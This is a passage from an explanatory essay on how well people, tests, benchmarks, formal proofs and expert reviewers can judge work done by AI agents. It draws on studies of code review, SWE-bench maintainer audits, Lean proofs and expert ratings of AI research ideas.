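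The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each doubled. The company made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Any automated review | 19% | 84% |

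Human reviewers did not work less. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month and gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment, some of which may have followed a careful reading that found no problems. If the percentages cover the same period as the growth in volume, every 100 pull requests at the start became 310 by the end. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

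AI-written changes also took people longer. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. After the target came in, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), by Zhong, Noei and colleagues, instead found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds over AI-written code than over human-written code. That figure comes from 278,790 review conversations, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a research summary.

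At the company, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if reviewers had begun to let many more faults through. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were also no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the code base than to add a new feature to it.

He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Developers undo a change only if they notice a serious problem, and two weeks may be too short to notice one. The researchers could not see which files a later fix touched, or count failures in service. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-written. A slow decline in how easy the code was to maintain would not have shown up.

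Public projects leave even more agent-written code without a recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), by Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. By its count, about 39% had a recorded review, and about 16% had a review that involved people. Of the reviewed pull requests, 59% were reviewed only by agents and 10% only by people. More than a quarter of the human comments were attempts to steer an agent.

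Such counts probably miss some human review, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without comment. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, point out that some developers now review code in conversation with an agent, which leaves no pull request comments to count.

Work can also pile up after review. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Eastwood's summary of the study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work unattended, because they can't release software themselves, so it is fairer to compare it with the 140% rise in coding from the other tools. The researchers blame the gap on human steps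 that AI hasn't sped up, including review, testing and turning a program into something people want.

That explanation fits the doubled load on reviewers at He's company. But a low number of releases doesn't mean reviewers were stopping bad code. Developers may have abandoned projects that worked well, and the researchers found that downloads had not risen to match the surge in new apps since early 2025.

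### Why merged agent code causes no more bugs

The best direct comparison found no sign that agent-written code causes more trouble than human-written code once merged, despite overloaded reviewers and many silent approvals. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with 2,275 human-written ones from popular Python projects. The researchers searched the projects' histories for later changes whose descriptions contained words such as "fix" or "crash", then traced the repaired code back to the change that had introduced it.

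They split each project's use of agents into four periods. In every period, a smaller share of the agent-written pull requests than of the others introduced a bug. The differences were tiny, and only the one in the last period was statistically significant, so the two groups were probably about equal.

This result could mean that the agents were good, that reviewers kept out the bad work, or that developers gave agents the easy jobs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents mostly received repetitive, well-defined tasks, which presumably carry less risk whoever does them.

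Their figures are consistent with review having a large effect or none. Maintainers decided on 9,428 agent-written pull requests, merging 77% and rejecting the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the merged ones were faulty, or 7.7 of every 100 pull requests. If none of the 23 rejected changes was faulty, about 8% of the agents' work was faulty and reviewers caught none of it. If all 23 were faulty, about 31% of the work was faulty and reviewers caught three-quarters of it.

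A study by Peralta and colleagues, cited by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, helps narrow this range. Peralta and colleagues read 717 agent-written pull requests and found that only about 36% of the rejections happened because the agent had failed to do the task correctly. In the example, that rate would mean that about 16% of the work was faulty before review and that reviewers caught roughly half of the faulty work. They also found that only 15% of the merged changes had needed feedback or repairs from a person, so maintainers seem to mostly accept or reject agents' changes and seldom correct them.

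Selection by task is harder to rule out with historical data. Researchers could address it by randomly assigning the same tasks to people and agents, then having specialists examine every submission, including those that reviewers rejected.

### Local faults and poor design choices

The method that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used works best for local faults, such as a loop that runs one time too many. When a developer corrects the loop, the method can trace the old line to whoever wrote it. It does much worse with omissions, because a developer who adds a missing permission check may only add new lines, leaving no old line to trace.

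Poor design choices are even harder to count. Nikos's single-blind rule works exactly as coded, so it would count as sound in the statistics unless someone later replaced it and described the replacement as a fix.

Other studies cited by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues measure something closer to design quality, and their results are less favourable to agents. Popescu and colleagues compared about 110,000 pull requests and found that developers later rewrote or removed agent-written code more often than human-written code. Huang and colleagues found that agents duplicated more code and that reviewers rarely objected. Agarwal and colleagues linked the use of agents to growing complexity. These measures are still indirect, because a team may rewrite sound code when its plans change.

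Some design faults don't appear in any single change, so each change might pass review. In an interview with Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and decided differently elsewhere.

The experiments with people barely address design. The bugs that Pădurean and colleagues planted were local and mostly tiny. The unplanted bugs in their study often came from a misunderstanding of the task, which is nearer to Nikos's problem, but every exercise had a correct answer. Khojah and colleagues planted signs of poor structure along with ordinary faults but didn't measure whether people detected either. So the common finding that people repair local faults well after a warning doesn't show how often reviewers would question a working choice that the code's owner would have made differently.

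### Showing reviewers more than the change

A reviewer who sees only a diff has to guess what the user asked for and why the agent chose its solution. Several companies now offer to store that information with the code. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents by companies, maintainers and others about the future of pull requests. In 22 of them, the writers complained that projects lose the prompts and decisions behind agent-written code. None of these writers had tested whether keeping such records helps reviewers find defects.

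Treude and Baltes plan to test it. Developers will review agent-written changes under four conditions:

1. the change alone;
2. the change with the prompt that led to it;
3. the change with a short summary of the reasons for it;
4. the change with the full record of the agent's session.

The researchers will measure the defects found, the false alarms, whether each decision to accept or reject is correct, and the time taken. False alarms matter because a reviewer could find every defect by objecting to every line. The planned study would fill the main gap left by the eye-tracking and student experiments, since it will count what reviewers find in changes that agents actually wrote.

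Each condition might affect a reviewer of Nikos's site differently. The change alone would show that authors can't see reviewers' names. The prompt would show that Nikos had asked only for access control, which might lead the reviewer to ask him what kind of blind review he wanted. A summary could discourage that question if it made the choice sound settled, as the line in the agent's plan did. The full record would show whether the agent had considered double-blind review, but if it hadn't, the reviewer would read a long transcript without finding any mention of it.

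Researchers could learn more about goal-level delegation from the experiment if it included such cases. They could first ask each project's owner what they would want on several points the prompt leaves open, then use some changes that go against those wishes and some that contain ordinary bugs. Scoring the two kinds separately would show whether the extra information helps reviewers with both. The prompt might help them notice what the owner had left undecided, while the full record might help mainly with faulty lines.

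## Whether passing tests and proofs can replace a user's judgement

Human reviewers would matter much less if a machine could determine whether an agent's work had succeeded. The user would supply a check, the agent would keep trying until its work passed, and nobody would need to understand the solution. This already works for problems whose answers are easy to verify, such as factoring, where the user can multiply the factors without knowing how the agent found them. Software is usually checked automatically with a set of tests. Mathematicians can use a much stronger check, a proof that a computer verifies line by line.

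### What a test suite covers

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with what the test's writer expected. A program passes a suite of tests if every output matches, whatever it does with all other inputs. A careful tester picks inputs where mistakes are likely, so a pass is real evidence that the program is correct, but not a guarantee, though some developers treat it as one.

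Someone also has to decide what to expect of the solution. Nikos could write a test that logs in as an author and confirms that no reviewer's name appears. But he would think to test whether reviewers can see authors' names only if he remembered double-blind review.

Tests can also reject good work. *SWE-sweep* (2026), which examines whether agents can find and fix bugs unaided, gives examples of tests that are too specific because they require the original programmer's design choices. One required the exact wording of an error message, so an equally correct fix with different wording would fail. Another accepted only version numbers with exactly two parts, so it would reject a fix that read 2.18.1 as (2, 18, 1).

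Such problems are common even in the tests that researchers use to compare AI models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public programming tasks. In one review, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken. In another, experienced engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests enforced details missing from the instructions, while others checked so little that incomplete work could pass.

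Passing tests is even weaker evidence when the tests don't check what was supposed to change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes in which coding agents tried to make programs faster. Only one in nine included a test of speed. In most of the merged changes, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the change had achieved anything. Nine of the 30 merged changes brought no significant speedup or made the program slower.

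### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a direct comparison between tests and expert judgement. The comparison used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects that uses tests to check whether an agent's change succeeds. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest.

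The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, and METR's main analysis used only those that had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each change, and asked them to decide as they normally would but to overlook missing tests.

The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human-written changes (68%). All 47 had previously been merged, so this figure gives an idea of how noisy expert judgement is. Maintainers differ in taste, and a project's standards can change after a merge. These maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. On average they rated the human-written changes about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small problems. One maintainer's rejection is therefore weak evidence that a change is bad, whoever wrote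 it.

METR allowed for this noise by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68. Its averages imply that of 100 tasks, the agents passed the tests on about 58 and the maintainers would have merged about 23. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives 34, which is 24 points below the test score. METR says that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not be merged, even after the adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that the maintainers sometimes rejected good changes by mistake but never accepted bad ones. If they had accepted 10% of the bad ones, the number of good changes would be about 30 instead of 34.

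The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a change:

- **Core functionality.** The change didn't resolve the issue, or it had bugs.
- **Damage elsewhere.** The change solved the problem but broke other code.
- **Code quality.** The code was wordy, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two would worry any user. The third might not matter to Nikos, who will never read his site's code, so the 24-point gap may overstate the failures he would notice. But minor flaws don't explain most of the gap. Even when METR counted a change as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the agents' scores were only about half their test scores.

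METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their changes after review. METR expects better instructions to resolve many of the quality problems. The five models it tested date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing with newer models, but that evidence largely disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available when released.

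*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up with newer models. It presents a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the marking criteria, and a change scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would refuse it for failing. In June 2026, the best model scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5% on a harder version in October.

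These scores suggest that newer models still fall short of maintainers' standards on difficult work. They don't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because the graders apply written criteria instead of asking maintainers for new decisions, and Cognition chose hard tasks.

One FrontierCode task shows why ordinary tests can miss an important quality problem. The agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly to the same place. The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through the function, so a test that checks only the program's current output would pass either version. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there.

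FrontierCode can catch this because a maintainer thought of it and wrote it down. Lu and colleagues report that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, including attempts to cheat their own criteria. That is reasonable for a benchmark that will grade many models, but for a single website, the same process might take a user as much work as building the site.

### Conventions that the code doesn't reveal

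An AI reviewer might supply requirements that the user forgot, since it knows a lot about how programs in many fields should behave. Zietsman (2026) tested this with small functions that each contained one planted bug. Claude caught all five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, every time. It did worse when the code was wrong only by a field's conventions. For example, one function estimated interest rates with a method that bond markets don't use. Claude missed this in all five attempts, each time raising a different concern and declaring the function correct.

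In a larger experiment, four AI reviewers each examined five functions five times without a specification. The table shows how many of the five attempts caught each bug.

| Planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Medical code not allowed as a main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
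| Wrong check on a ship's identity number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong rule for an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The reviewers caught the bug in 57 of the 100 attempts. In the fuel example, the rule requires a reserve of 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, and the code swapped them. In all five attempts, Claude's review gave the swapped figures as the official ones. Gemini's review was right every time, but a user who didn't know the rule would have had to decide which to believe.

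Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which are short scenarios that state what should happen in a given case and can be run as tests. These caught every bug, but the comparison favours them heavily because Zietsman already knew where the bugs were when writing them. The experiments were also tiny, and two of the four reviewers used Anthropic models. Still, the experiments show that a convention is easy to check once someone has written it down. Zietsman had to repeat an early run of the interest-rate experiment because the functions' descriptions stated the conventions, which gave the reviewer something to compare the code with.

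All of these conventions were published somewhere. Nikos's conference might have its own unpublished rule, such as letting reviewers see the authors' names only after they submit a score. No AI reviewer could learn that rule from its training data, and Zietsman suggests that the problem is most serious for unpublished rules like this.

### Tools that look for different faults

Some faults are wrong in any program, whatever its owner wants, so a tool can look for them without a specification. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, compared four kinds of check on 8,918 short C++ programs for programming contests. Three open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, wrote 7,223 of them, and people wrote the rest. The checks worked as follows:

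1. Functional tests ran each program on sample inputs and compared the answers.
2. Static analysis searched the code for suspicious patterns without running it.
3. Sanitizers watched the program run on the sample inputs and reported errors such as reading memory it shouldn't.
4. A model checker searched mathematically for any input that would cause such an error, following each loop for at most ten rounds.

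Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker flagged 1,280, but only 120 programs appeared on both lists, less than 7% of all those flagged.

Much of this disagreement comes from the limits of the tools. The sanitizers flagged 537 programs that the model checker did not. The model checker reached no verdict on 438 of these, usually because it ran out of time, and found no error in the other 99. One of those 99 had a counter that overflowed after about two billion rounds of a loop, but the model checker followed only ten. Many of the model checker's own warnings involved inputs that the contest rules excluded. But even among programs on which the model checker reached a verdict, the overlap between the tools was under 9%.

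The tools also gave conflicting results on whether AI-written code was worse. It had about twice the odds of an error as human code according to the sanitizers, but lower odds according to the model checker. Passing the tests did not rule out errors. The sanitizers flagged 14 of the 764 AI-written programs that had passed every test, and 27 of the 748 human-written ones. Mahmud and colleagues used small models well behind the current leaders, so the error rates are weak evidence about today's agents. The low overlap is more likely to hold for today's agents, because it appeared in human code too.

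A user can catch more faults by running all of these tools than by running only one, but none of them would flag a single-blind site that used its memory correctly.

### Accepting a proof that nobody conceived

Mathematics offers the best case for automatic checking. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that every step in a formal proof is so basic that a computer can verify it mechanically. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and its proof, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results.

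On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, and OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day. The conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, says that waves can focus to an extreme degree only briefly, and that the focusing is far weaker at a typical moment. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that people had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, while the model's proof covers every dimension. The proof also settles two other famous problems that follow from the conjecture.

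The key to the proof is an auxiliary equation that the model constructed. A mathematician who would never have thought of that equation can still accept the result. The kernel has checked every step, so she doesn't have to decide whether the idea is promising or whether the argument only sounds convincing. She still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, for example that it covers every dimension and measures focusing in the right way. She should also check that the proof adds no assumptions.

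This largely removes Wentworth's worry about work that wins approval by fooling the judge, since an AI system gains nothing by making a false step look plausible to the kernel. Formal checking can also save a great deal of effort. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but the formal proof that Anthropic's agents produced in September ran to about 13 million lines, according to Quanta Magazine.

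The statement still needs careful reading. The twin prime conjecture says that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If someone formalises it but leaves out the words "greater than n", the primes 3 and 5 are enough to prove it. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the result would be trivial. If the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof, a mistake in the statement could go undetected by Lean's kernel.

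Checking that formal statements match the original problems can lag well behind the proofs. OpenAI released 719 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October, and 300 of them had Lean versions, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

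A Lean proof also proves only its formal statement. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an exotic sphere, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. One such sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof for one. The accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that this claim is broader than the one Lean checked.

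### Why most projects have no statement to prove

The local smoothing conjecture had a precise statement for 35 years before anyone proved it in full, and a whole community agreed on what it meant. Nikos has one sentence about access control. Someone could still turn part of it into a formal statement:

For every paper p and every user u, if u is an author of p, then u cannot see who reviewed p.

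An agent might well be able to prove this about his site, but the proof's value would depend on the definition of "see". If "see" means that the name appears on the page, the site could satisfy the statement even though the server sent the name to the author's browser. A better definition would cover everything the server sends.

Even with the right definition, the statement is true of both a single-blind site and a double-blind one, so proving it would not help Nikos choose between them.

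Writing formal statements can reveal some choices the user forgot to make. Nikos also wants administrators to see every detail of every paper. If he is an administrator and has submitted a paper himself, that rule contradicts his first rule. A tool could detect the contradiction, and he would then have to decide. But the tool can compare only the rules he has written down, and as Wentworth argued about hired programmers, writing them all down can take as much work as writing the code.

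Business strategy is even harder to formalise. An agent can prove that a budget adds up, or that a plan makes a profit if sales reach 10,000 units. But sales depend on customers and competitors, so the agent has to assume that figure in its proof. The user still has to judge whether the assumption is realistic, which is the difficult part of evaluating the plan.

### Correct proofs that few people understand

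Many mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. In September 2026, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study published recommendations for AI companies. Сизов (2026), in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, reports that OpenAI's October release of 719 manuscripts fell short of them, especially on the need for people to understand the results. Only ten of the manuscripts came with an account of the model's reasoning.

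OpenAI partly accepts the criticism. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised better exposition in future releases. When it published the local smoothing proof, it called the new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

Mathematicians had the same difficulty before AI. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, took tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood the proof. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced a formal version, having found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Mathematicians no longer have to trust that their colleagues checked every page, but having a formal version doesn't mean that anyone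 understands the whole argument.

How much this matters depends on what someone wants to do with the result. A mathematician who only needs to know that the local smoothing conjecture is true can rely on Lean. One who hopes to use the auxiliary equation on another problem has to understand why it works. Software owners more often need that kind of understanding, because they keep changing their programs. If Nikos's successor wants to switch the site to double-blind review next year, a proof that the old rules worked won't show her which parts of the code to change.

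## Whether experts recognise good proposals they would not have made

Most research ideas, engineering designs and business strategies have no test suite to pass or formal statement to prove, so people rely on experts to judge them. Expertise would have solved Nikos's problem, since anyone who has run a few conferences knows about double-blind review. But an agent can also propose something that experts in the field have never considered, and they then have to judge it without having seen anything similar succeed or fail.

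An expert may reject a good proposal because it is unfamiliar, or accept a bad one because it sounds plausible. The second mistake is easier to study because people carry out the proposals they accept, but usually don't find out how a rejected one would have done.

### How medical researchers score unfamiliar ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied human proposals in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 proposals for research on an endocrine-related disease. The organisers recruited 142 of the school's researchers, only some of whom worked on the disease, and gave each 15 randomly chosen proposals. The researchers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what the other evaluators thought.

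Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. A librarian chose the keywords from a standard medical vocabulary. A proposal with 12 keywords, which is close to the average, has 66 pairs, so if 33 were new, the share would be 50%. The researchers ranked the proposals by this share.

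The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than otherwise similar proposals with the least novelty, a large penalty, slightly more than the standard deviation of all the scores. A little novelty raised scores, though, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

This estimate depends heavily on how Boudreau and colleagues calculated it. They used 689 of the 2,130 scores and adjusted for each proposal's topic, length and references, and for its author's record. Without these adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points. They argue that the adjustments make the comparison fair. Adding more hardly changed the result, but they could not assign novelty at random. They also never learned which proposals were good, so the most novel ones may have deserved their low scores.

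The experiment gives better evidence about expertise because evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals. Evaluators whose own publications were closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did. Boudreau and colleagues think that close experts notice more of a proposal's problems. If so, an expert from a neighbouring field will tend to rate an agent's plan more favourably than a specialist would.

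The scores were also noisy, like the decisions of the maintainers who reviewed merged code. If only the closest expert had scored each proposal, instead of about 14 evaluators, the proposals would have moved 32 places on average in the ranking of 150. A random shuffle would have moved them about 50 places.

### Criticisms that other reviewers missed

A criticism is easier to judge than a research plan, because an expert can look for the fault it describes. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to judge reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some reviews came from the journals' own reviewers and others from agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers divided the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms, and the scientists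 spent 469 hours rating them in up to three steps:

1. They decided whether the criticism was correct, meaning that it was clear and the paper really had the problem.
2. If it was correct, they rated its significance from 0 to 2.
3. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table shows averages across papers, and its last column gives the share of criticisms that earned full marks at every step.

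| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of its criticisms earned full marks. The AI systems could raise at most five points per paper, while people had no limit. Kim and colleagues see this limit as a handicap for the AI systems, but it also encourages a reviewer to leave out minor points. In total, the scientists gave full marks 544 times to the best human reviewers and 259 times to GPT-5.2.

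About 26% of the AI systems' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 82% of these correct and gave 48% of them full marks. So experts can recognise good points that their colleagues didn't make. But the points weren't necessarily strange to them, since human reviewers of the same paper mostly raised different points from one another.

Some of the most serious criticisms came from reading the code submitted with a paper. One paper described a wireless health-monitoring patch whose motion sensor took up to 800 readings a second. Gemini 3.0 Pro found that the submitted program paused for half a second in each cycle, which limited it to about two readings a second. The scientist who rated this criticism wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code, and that the paper's core data were wrong if the code was correct. The researchers may have used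 a different program for their measurements, so the criticism doesn't prove that the data are wrong.

Another scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, and said that doing this regularly would take too much time.

Some of the experts judging these criticisms didn't read the code either. On one paper, a scientist checked three criticisms with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a fourth by asking Claude Opus 4.6, and was told it was correct. One of the four had come from Claude Opus 4.5, so the scientist was using an Anthropic tool to check an Anthropic model's criticism. A scientist rating a different paper agreed with a criticism of its code without examining the code. The ratings of these criticisms are therefore weaker evidence of what experts can judge for themselves.

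Expertise helped the scientists reject criticisms that would have sounded reasonable to an outsider. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough material for others to reproduce its analysis. One of the scientists explained that CERN keeps such material internally and that authors aren't expected to release it. In their comments, the scientists complained 54 times that AI reviewers ignored a field's norms, and 37 times that the reviewers asked for something already in the paper.

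But an expert can also dismiss a sound point because it goes against the norms of their field. One scientist gave less weight to an AI reviewer's statistical objections because the scientist thought machine-learning researchers no longer care much about statistical rigour. Kim and colleagues had only the experts' judgments to tell them what was correct, so they couldn't count such mistakes. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% on how significant it was.

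### Research ideas before and after the experiments

A research idea takes much longer to check than a reported fault. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed ideas from experts' first impressions to finished experiments. They started from their 2024 study, in which 49 researchers and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas for new ways of prompting language models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Then 79 experts reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or the agent had written them. They rated the AI ideas as more novel and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

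In the follow-up, 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out one idea. The organisers assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones at random within each researcher's preferred topics, again without revealing the source. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. Then 58 experts reviewed the resulting code and short papers. The table shows the average scores of the same 43 ideas at both stages, on a scale from 1 to 10.

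| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' lead disappeared, but the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better in the end, because the final differences could easily be due to chance when each idea is counted once.

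Human ideas kept their scores in the second round on everything except the overall rating, so harsher reviewing can't explain the drop in the AI ideas' scores. Si and colleagues compared the reviewers' comments and found that those who saw only the idea often assumed it would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", and added that the method might well prove ineffective.

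Second-round reviewers could see whether the method worked. They also noticed weak comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements, which first-round reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. A careful critic might have raised some of these problems from the plan alone, and one aim of debate between AI systems is to draw out such criticism.

Some AI ideas were also impractical. Six of them called for experts or native speakers to rate a model's output, and the participants replaced these people with automatic ratings to save time and money. In one case, the plan to use native speakers had been a major reason for the idea's high excitement score. Leaving out these six ideas didn't change the overall result. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

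The way the agent chose its ideas may have contributed to the drop, as in the example of the 100 conference sites. If the ranking model and the human reviewers rated ideas more highly for the same superficial features, the chosen ideas would tend to have those features whether or not the method worked. Si and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Someone choosing between two proposals mainly needs to know how often the higher-rated one turns out better. The correlation between the overall scores before and after the experiments was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that the higher-rated of two ideas finishes ahead with probability

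1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This gives 55% for the human ideas and 47% for the AI ideas, both close to chance. With so few projects, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 69% for human ideas and 34% to 60% for AI ideas. An average of only a handful of reviewers' scores is also noisy, which hides some of whatever skill they have.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and a current agent would probably write better ideas. But the reviewers were people, and there is little reason to think people have since become better at predicting experimental results. Using AI reviewers instead could bring other problems. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews focus too much on technical validity, and less on novelty than expert reviews do.

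### Chip layouts that engineers can't interpret

An engineer can sometimes get a clear result from a design that nobody understands. In 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues described an AI method for designing the metal structures that guide high-frequency signals on radio chips. An engineer normally adjusts the dimensions of a familiar shape, but the AI method starts with the required behaviour and searches for any pattern of metal that would produce it. A neural network quickly predicts how each pattern will affect the signals, so the search takes minutes.

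The layouts look random, and Sengupta said that people can't really understand them. The team could simulate the structures, build chips and measure how they performed, so it didn't need to judge the layouts by eye. An engineer who went by appearance could have rejected layouts that worked. Accepting every layout would also have been a mistake, since Sengupta said that the method still makes errors that human designers have to correct.

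As with software tests, someone has to think of what to measure. A chip can handle signals correctly in the laboratory and still fail after a year of heat and vibration. An experienced engineer may foresee this failure in a conventional layout by comparing it with similar designs, but has no such comparison for a layout unlike any they have seen.

### Winning moves and business advice

Games also have clear results, but it can be hard to tell which decision produced them. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished experts, and some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move. The win alone doesn't prove the move was good, because many other moves followed it, but players could analyse the position afterwards and try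 the idea in their own games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether top players could learn such ideas deliberately. They extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, and found positions that illustrated each concept. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and four players are too few to estimate its usual size.

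The grandmasters also had good reason to look for merit in a strange move, because they knew AlphaZero was stronger than any human player. A user who receives a strange business plan from an AI doesn't know that the AI is better than people at business planning.

Unfamiliar ideas may also be harder to explain when an AI system doesn't organise its knowledge as people do. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another grandmaster-level chess program in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of its neural network. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which are responsible for its superior play.

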